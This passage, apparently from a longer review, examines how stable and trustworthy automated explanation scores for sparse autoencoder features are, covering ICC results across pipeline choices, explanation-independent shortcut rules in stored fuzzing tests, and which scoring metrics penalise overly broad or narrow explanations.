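If an explanation gets a detection score of 0.9, it should get a similar score on different snippets, and an explanation written for another feature should score lower in its place. The pipeline doesn't guarantee either result. Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether scores repeat. Xupeng Chen, in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested whether a simple rule could get a good score without using the explanation.

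### The intraclass correlation

To measure whether scores repeat, van der Ben and colleagues score the same features several times and compute the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The between-feature variance comes from lasting differences among features, and the within-feature variance comes from changes in one feature's score between repeats. An ICC of 1 means each feature's score is the same in every repeat. An ICC near 0 means the scores contain almost no lasting information about which features have better explanations. By the usual convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good.

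Suppose we score three features on one random draw of snippets and then on another. The table shows two possible outcomes for the second draw.

| Feature | First draw | Second draw, if scores are steady | Second draw, if they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In the steady case, the variance between a feature's two scores averages 0.0033. The feature averages (0.85, 0.70 and 0.55) have a variance of 0.0225. Noise alone would contribute half of 0.0033 to that variance, because each average is taken over two scores. Subtracting this leaves a between-feature variance of 0.0208. The ICC is 0.0208/(0.0208 + 0.0033), or 0.86.

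In the unsteady case, the within-feature variance is 0.0233, and the features' averages differ by less than noise alone would produce. The estimated between-feature variance is therefore slightly negative, and so is the ICC, at −0.22. A negative ICC gives no evidence of lasting differences between features. The average score is 0.7 every time, so reporting only averages would hide the problem.

### Changing one part of the pipeline at a time

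Van der Ben and colleagues used SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model, and aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment. They computed simulation, detection and fuzzing scores, along with FADE's purity score, and changed one thing at a time:

- **Corpus:** the Pile (a mixed collection on which the SAEs were trained), cleaned web text called C4, Wikipedia, or computer code from GitHub.
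- **Draw:** five random sets of ten snippets, each taken from the feature's 100 strongest.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Wording:** the original explanation or one of three paraphrases.

The table gives the ICC for Pythia and then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
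| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection is the most stable score overall, mainly because it changes little with a different explainer or a paraphrase. But its stability is poor when the corpus or the draw changes. Fuzzing is below 0.5 in every row, including the last, where the explanation's meaning stays the same.

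The result for fuzzing may not apply to other versions of the test. Van der Ben and colleagues' average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, where chance is 0.5, while Paulo and colleagues' version had medians of about 0.75. If nearly every feature scores close to chance, there are few stable differences between features for the ICC to measure. Van der Ben and colleagues tested fuzzing only on activating snippets, which makes the test harder, so their result is strong evidence against that version and weaker evidence against the others.

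The simulation score can depend heavily on the draw. For one Pythia feature, the explainer wrote nearly the same explanation from all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Since the explanation hardly changed, the difference must come from the rest of the test, most likely the snippets used for scoring. Across all the experiments, explanations of the same feature were similar even where their scores were not, so similar explanations do not show that a score is stable.

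### The top ten features

People often use scores to pick features for closer study, so it matters whether the same features score highest across conditions. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features in each pair of conditions using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share one feature, they contain 19 different features, and the index is 1/19. The researchers then divided the index by the value expected from random lists.

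With simulation on Pythia, the top ten features from two draws overlapped slightly less than random lists would. With detection, the two lists shared about one feature, which is about twice the chance level. Fuzzing produced the most overlap on Pythia, with two or three shared features. On Apertus, the overlap was about at chance for both simulation and detection. But when only the wording changed, the top ten by detection on Pythia had about nine features in common.

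A researcher who chooses the ten best-explained features from a single draw would therefore probably choose almost entirely different ones from the next draw.

### Do the averages hold?

Averages were much steadier than individual scores in most of the experiments. For Pythia, the average detection score was between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four corpora. The average simulation score varied more, from 0.57 on code to 0.71 on the Pile.

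Simulation is the exception, with scores that varied widely between draws. On Pythia, the five draws averaged 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. This variation can't be ordinary sampling noise, because differences between individual snippets should mostly average out over so many features. On Apertus, a different model with different features, the same five draws averaged almost the same scores: 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Purity shows a similar match between the two models. The cause is more likely to be something the two experiments shared, such as a random seed that put the snippets in a particular order, than the snippets themselves.

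If so, the ICCs for simulation and purity in the "draw" row may reflect this setup as much as the scores in general. But a shift that raised or lowered every feature's score equally would not change the ranking, and the top-ten lists show that the ranking changed too. Detection averages stayed between 0.60 and 0.63 across draws on both models, so the poor ICC for detection needs another explanation.

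Much of it may be the size of the test. Detection used ten activating and ten silent snippets, so changing one answer moves the score by 0.05. In the draw experiment, the standard deviation of detection scores across features was also about 0.05, so a single answer mattered as much as a typical difference between features. Averaging over several draws would help. If the errors are independent, the average of *m* draws has a reliability of

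$$\frac{m \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (m-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

Detection scores on Pythia had an ICC of 0.18 for one draw. Five draws would raise it to about 0.5, and 14 would raise it to 0.75. On Apertus, where the ICC for one draw was 0.07, reaching the same levels would take about 14 and 40 draws. Paulo and colleagues used 100 snippets of each kind when they compared ways of writing explanations, so their scores should be more repeatable than these.

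### Why a different corpus may deserve a different score

A random draw is arbitrary, so it should not affect which features look interpretable, but the choice of corpus reasonably can. Wikipedia contains few comments in assembly code, so a feature that responds to them may fire there on something else, if it fires at all. A lower score on Wikipedia would then be correct. The BERT study found that neuron 221 appeared to have different meanings in different corpora.

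One Pythia feature had an explanation about bacterial species on the Pile and about computer viruses on GitHub. Its simulation scores were fairly high on all four corpora, from 0.69 to 0.88, so the feature may represent a broad idea of infection. Another feature seemed to be about products and services on the Pile but about "disclosures, revelations, or directives" on Wikipedia, where its simulation score fell from 0.81 to 0.44. The feature may have two meanings, or the explainer may have found a pattern in unhelpful examples.

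Van der Ben and colleagues argue that specialised features can't explain all the disagreement between corpora, because agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, both general collections. But they sampled only 320,000 tokens from each, in 10,000 sequences of 32. Of the 258 Pythia features with at least one example in the Pile sample, only 143 had ten. Two small samples of very similar text can contain quite different examples of a rare feature, so some of the disagreement between corpora is probably sampling noise, like that between draws.

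### Pipeline choices and SAE architecture

This matters mainly because papers use explanation scores to argue that one type of SAE is better than another. So Van der Ben and colleagues also scored three types on each model: a standard ReLU SAE, a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one. They then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the architecture and how much from the four pipeline choices.

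The architecture accounted for at most 3 percent, except for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15 percent. For simulation and purity, the corpus and the draw together accounted for at least 85 percent on both models. The corpus was the largest source for detection and for fuzzing on Pythia. The wording was the largest source for fuzzing on Apertus.

These percentages are for the scores of individual features. Comparisons between two SAEs average over hundreds of features, which removes much of the noise if both SAEs go through the same pipeline. The averages are harder to compare when the pipelines differ. On Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.76 for the standard SAE and 0.60 for the Matryoshka SAE, the largest gap between architectures on that model. Switching from the Pile to GitHub code lowered the BatchTopK SAE's average by 0.14, nearly as much. Two papers that used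 different text could therefore report scores for the same SAE that differ by about this amount.

Van der Ben and colleagues describe the differences between the Apertus SAEs as small, but the average detection scores they report, 0.70 for BatchTopK and 0.62 for Matryoshka, are about 0.7 standard deviations apart, which is usually considered a medium to large effect. The Matryoshka SAE also had a smaller dictionary and longer training, so its architecture may not be the cause. Still, the study does not show that architecture never matters.

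The study tested one layer of each model and always used Gemini Flash as the scorer. *C2R* (2026), which proposes a change to SAE training, scored 128 features from each SAE with GPT-5-mini and again with GPT-5. The correlation between the two sets of scores was between 0.81 and 0.94, depending on the SAE. This is some evidence that scores don't depend heavily on the choice of scorer, although both scorers come from the same company and may make similar mistakes.

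Another response to instability is to give several possible explanations instead of one. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) repeatedly resamples the data, labels the neuron each time and returns a set of likely concepts. Under certain assumptions, this method can guarantee a minimum probability that the set includes the right concept. The right concept has to be on a list of candidates fixed in advance, which makes the method harder to apply to SAE explanations written freely by a language model.

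### A clue in the number of marks

A score can be the same every time and still be misleading. A stability check can't find a clue to the answers that appears in every version of a test, because the clue never makes the score vary. Chen looked for such clues in several public pipelines, including the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, where the scorer decides whether the marked tokens in a snippet fit the explanation.

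Each of these tests for GPT-2 Small has about 20 snippets that activate the feature, with the right tokens marked, and five silent snippets with arbitrary tokens marked. The program that builds the tests does the following:

1. In each activating snippet, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30 percent of the highest in that snippet.
2. It counts all the tokens in those snippets with an activation above zero, computes the average per snippet and rounds up. Call the result *n*.
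3. In each silent snippet, it marks *n* tokens.

The second step counts weakly active tokens that the first step leaves unmarked, and then rounds up. The silent snippets therefore tend to have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 for the activating ones. A rule can exploit this difference without using the text or the explanation. It labels snippets with exactly *n* marks "wrongly marked" and all others "correctly marked".

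In the simplest case, the stored test for feature 24,047, every activating snippet has one mark and every silent one has two. This could happen if the feature fired on an average of 1.2 tokens per activating snippet, which rounds up to 2, but the extra tokens were all too weak to be marked.

| Snippets | Marks in each | The rule's answer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 activating | 1 | Correctly marked | 20 of 20 |
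| 5 silent | 2 | Wrongly marked | 5 of 5 |

The rule's balanced accuracy is ½(20/20 + 5/5), or 1. It would get the same score if the explanation said "types of cheese".

This rule had an average balanced accuracy of 0.969 over 1,001 stored tests of 500 randomly chosen features, compared with 0.838 for the language models on the same tests. On 27 tests for Gemma 2 2B, the rule scored 0.981 and the language models scored 0.794.

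The comparison favours the rule, because Chen gives it *n*, which the scorers aren't given. A second rule uses only the marks in the test. It answers "correctly marked" whenever a snippet has fewer marks than the most heavily marked snippet in the test. This rule got 0.905 on the original GPT-2 features. Chen then preregistered a test of it on 500 new features, where it got 0.902 and the language models got 0.844. On the 27 Gemma tests, its lead was too uncertain to show that it did better. The second rule still has an advantage, because it uses the marks from the whole test, while the scorer receives five snippets at a time.

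Neuronpedia stored the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the program's code. The rebuilt tests put the snippets in the same order as the stored ones in all 2,030 runs. This is good evidence that the reconstruction is right, though nobody outside Neuronpedia can confirm which version of the code Neuronpedia used.

The position of the marks can also reveal the answer. In the GPT-2 tests, 91 percent of activating snippets have their strongest activation on the ninth of 17 tokens, because the program centres each snippet on that activation. A rule that answers "correctly marked" whenever the ninth token has a mark scores 0.979. Delphi no longer centres its snippets by default, but in silent snippets it always marks the token at the same position, where only 4 percent of activating snippets have a mark. A rule based on that position scored 0.978 in Chen's reconstruction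 of delphi's tests.

### Do language models use the clue?

A fuzzing score of 0.838 therefore isn't, by itself, evidence that the scorer used the explanation, though it may still have done so. To find out, Chen rebuilt the tests so that each silent snippet had the same marks as an activating snippet of the same length. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, no better than guessing. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only −0.001 (95 percent interval −0.005 to 0.003), so Llama had apparently not relied on the marks.

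Earlier results also support the claim that scores depend on the explanation. When Paulo and colleagues gave their scorer explanations of randomly chosen other features, its median fuzzing score fell to 0.51. A scorer that relied mainly on counting marks would still have scored high.

The evidence for other scorers is less complete. The other main scorer in the stored tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is no longer available, so Chen could not run the rebuilt tests on it. In its stored answers, it accepted correctly marked snippets 24 percentage points less often when the ninth token had no mark, which suggests that it may have used the position clue. Llama's acceptance rate for the same snippets fell by only about 4 points, which makes it less likely that Gemini's rate fell because these snippets are harder to judge. Neither model seems to have used the number of marks. Gemma 3 27B, which Chen used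 in place of Gemini, scored 0.028 higher without the clue, but a quarter of its responses were in the wrong format, so the comparison covers only 386 of the 500 features.

Chen also rescored one published comparison. Paulo and colleagues had found median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B and 0.73 for one of 16,000. When Llama did the scoring, removing the clue changed the gap between the dictionaries by only 0.004, so the clue did not create the published gap. But that gap did not reappear in Chen's tests, as we might expect given how much scores depend on the pipeline. The smaller dictionary scored slightly higher with or without the clue, and the difference could have been due to chance.

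### OpenAI's scoring texts

OpenAI's neuron scores have a related weakness. The scoring texts mix top-activating and random excerpts, so a scorer can get credit for distinguishing the two even if it can't tell which token the neuron fires on.

In the earlier example of a neuron that fires on "stop" after "never", suppose a scorer predicts 1 for every token of "We never stop singing" and 0 for every token of "The soup was cold". Its predictions don't distinguish "stop" from the other words in the sentence, but its simulation score is 0.46.

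Chen separates the two kinds of credit with the formula

$$r = W\sqrt{(1-T)(1-P)} + C\sqrt{TP}$$

The first term is the credit for ranking tokens correctly within excerpts, where *W* is the correlation after subtracting each excerpt's average. The second is the credit for predicting which excerpts have more activation, where *C* is the correlation between the excerpt averages. *T* is the share of the true activations' variance that lies between excerpts, and *P* is the same share for the predictions. If a scorer predicts the same number for every token in an excerpt, the first term is zero and the second can't exceed √*T*. In the example, √*T* is 0.46, so the scorer got the highest score possible for this kind of prediction.

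For 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, √*T* averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulation score averaged 0.160. Predicting each excerpt's average activation for every token in it would therefore have scored higher on average than GPT-4's simulations. OpenAI's files list the five top-activating excerpts first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 for all others gives 0.227, which is higher than GPT-4's score for 287 of the 400 neurons.

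GPT-4 did not see the excerpts in that order, so it could not have cheated in this way. Recognising the right kind of excerpt isn't cheating either, since a good explanation should make it possible. But the total score doesn't show how much credit comes from recognising excerpts, so a reader might wrongly assume that a scorer with 0.16 can usually find the right tokens.

### Clean text and shuffled explanations

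A *shuffled-explanation control* repeats the test with explanations that belong to other features. Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if the score with the real explanation beats every rule that ignores explanations and the score with a shuffled one does not.

To see whether any scorer could meet this standard, Chen built new tests for 49 GPT-2 features from ordinary web text. Most tests had five passages in which the feature fires and five random passages. The passages in which the feature fires were up to 64 tokens long and were cut so that the activation could be anywhere in the passage. Always predicting that the feature fires on the middle token now scored 0.003. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text.

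| Scorer | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Jev scored higher with the real explanation for 46 of the 49 features. Ranking tokens within passages accounted for 0.285 of its 0.331, so Jev did much more than recognise the right kind of text. On a detection test that used the original snippets without marks, Jev scored 0.80 with real explanations and 0.50 with shuffled ones.

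Both scorers clearly used the explanations, but an explanation can beat the shuffled control without being accurate. For a feature that fires only on equals signs, "words in mathematical text" would score far better than a shuffled explanation, even though it is much too broad.

Jev averaged 0.478 on the original stored snippets, considerably higher than on clean text. A follow-up test suggested that the difference came from the original snippets' length rather than from their revealing where the activation is. Shortening the passages from 64 to 17 tokens raised Jev's score by 0.084, while centring them on the activation had almost no effect. Scores from tests with different snippet lengths are therefore hard to compare, even when the snippets don't reveal the activation's position.

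Chen also tested whether the clues change which features rank highest. Jev's rankings of the features on the stored snippets and on clean text had a Spearman correlation of 0.73, and by the criteria Chen had set in advance, harm to the rankings was "not shown". This is weak reassurance because it is unknown whether the test would detect real harm. When Chen planted a clue in clean passages for half of the features, the test did not show harm in any of 200 trials, but the planted clue had raised scores without changing the ranking much, so there may have been no harm to find.

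The evidence is limited in other ways. Only one SAE had many stored tests, and the clean-text results cover 49 of its features. Jev's maker has not disclosed its design or training data. Chen did not try any current closed language model as a simulator.

### Which formulas notice a wrong explanation

Even when scores are stable and the tests contain no clues, the formula that turns a scorer's answers into a number may fail to penalise a bad explanation. Oikarinen et al. illustrate this with a neuron that fires on pets. The test has six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron fires on only the dogs and the cat.

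| Explanation | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Recall can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision can't distinguish "pet" from "dog". F1 combines them and is highest for the correct explanation.

Oikarinen et al. turned this into two tests of 18 measures. The *extra-labels test* makes a correct explanation too broad by doubling the inputs it covers, and the *missing-labels test* makes it too narrow by removing half of them. A measure's score should fall in both cases. To pass, it had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90 percent of units, in both real and simulated networks. The table shows the results for real units in vision and language models.

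| Measure | Units for which it fell when the explanation was too narrow | Units for which it fell when the explanation was too broad | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Yes |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | No |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | No |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | No |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | No |
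| Precision | 46% | 100% | No |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all levels of recall. The other two measures that passed were intersection over union and cosine similarity. Intersection over union always ranks explanations in the same order as F1. Cosine similarity, however, is sensitive to a unit's average activation.

Most of the scores described so far use measures that failed. Detection and fuzzing usually report balanced accuracy or AUROC, and OpenAI's simulation score is a correlation on top and random excerpts. Detection was the steadiest score in van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, but it can still give a broad explanation nearly the same score as a correct one.

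Units that rarely fire cause most of these failures. In the simulations, every measure except recall passed the extra-labels test for units that fire on more than 10 percent of inputs, but SAE features fire far less often than that.

Tests that generate text from the explanation have the opposite bias, partly because they count only the generated text as containing the concept, although the comparison text may contain it too. Oikarinen et al. suggest using generated text to measure precision and real text to measure recall, as Huang and colleagues did for neurons.

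Passing both tests is necessary but not sufficient. F1, for example, does not measure how strongly a feature fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested this on 80 artificial features, pairing each correct explanation with one that swapped the strong and moderate activations. A scoring method got one point for scoring the correct explanation higher and half a point for a tie. The paper's own method, which uses activation strength, averaged 0.42 points more than yes-or-no detection and 0.76 more than an adapted version of fuzzing. Since no method can average more than 1, fuzzing averaged at most 0.24, below the 0.5 it would get by tying every time. The researchers designed this test around the distinction their method captures, so it shows what on/off scores miss but not how often this matters for real features.

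### What to report alongside a score

Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report five things with every set of scores:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- how many activating examples they used and how they selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

For the last item, they propose a stability check that repeats the evaluation while changing one factor, by default the random draw. Scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the top features overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. The overlap threshold is very low. With 250 features and lists of ten, two lists can meet it while sharing fewer than one feature on average. Studying the top ten features individually would require much more overlap.

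Chen also proposes that researchers report the best result from a rule that ignores the explanation, cut passages so that the activation can fall anywhere in them, and mark silent snippets in the same way as activating ones. With simulation scores, they should also report the part of the score that comes from ranking tokens within passages. Oikarinen et al. add that researchers should not rely solely on a measure that fails their tests, and should score explanations on data separate from the data used to write them.

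Most of this costs little because a check can use a sample of the dictionary's features. At the Llama prices Paulo and colleagues quoted, detection scores for 250 features on five draws of 100 snippets each would cost about $7, and a shuffled-explanation control on one of those draws would add about $1.50.
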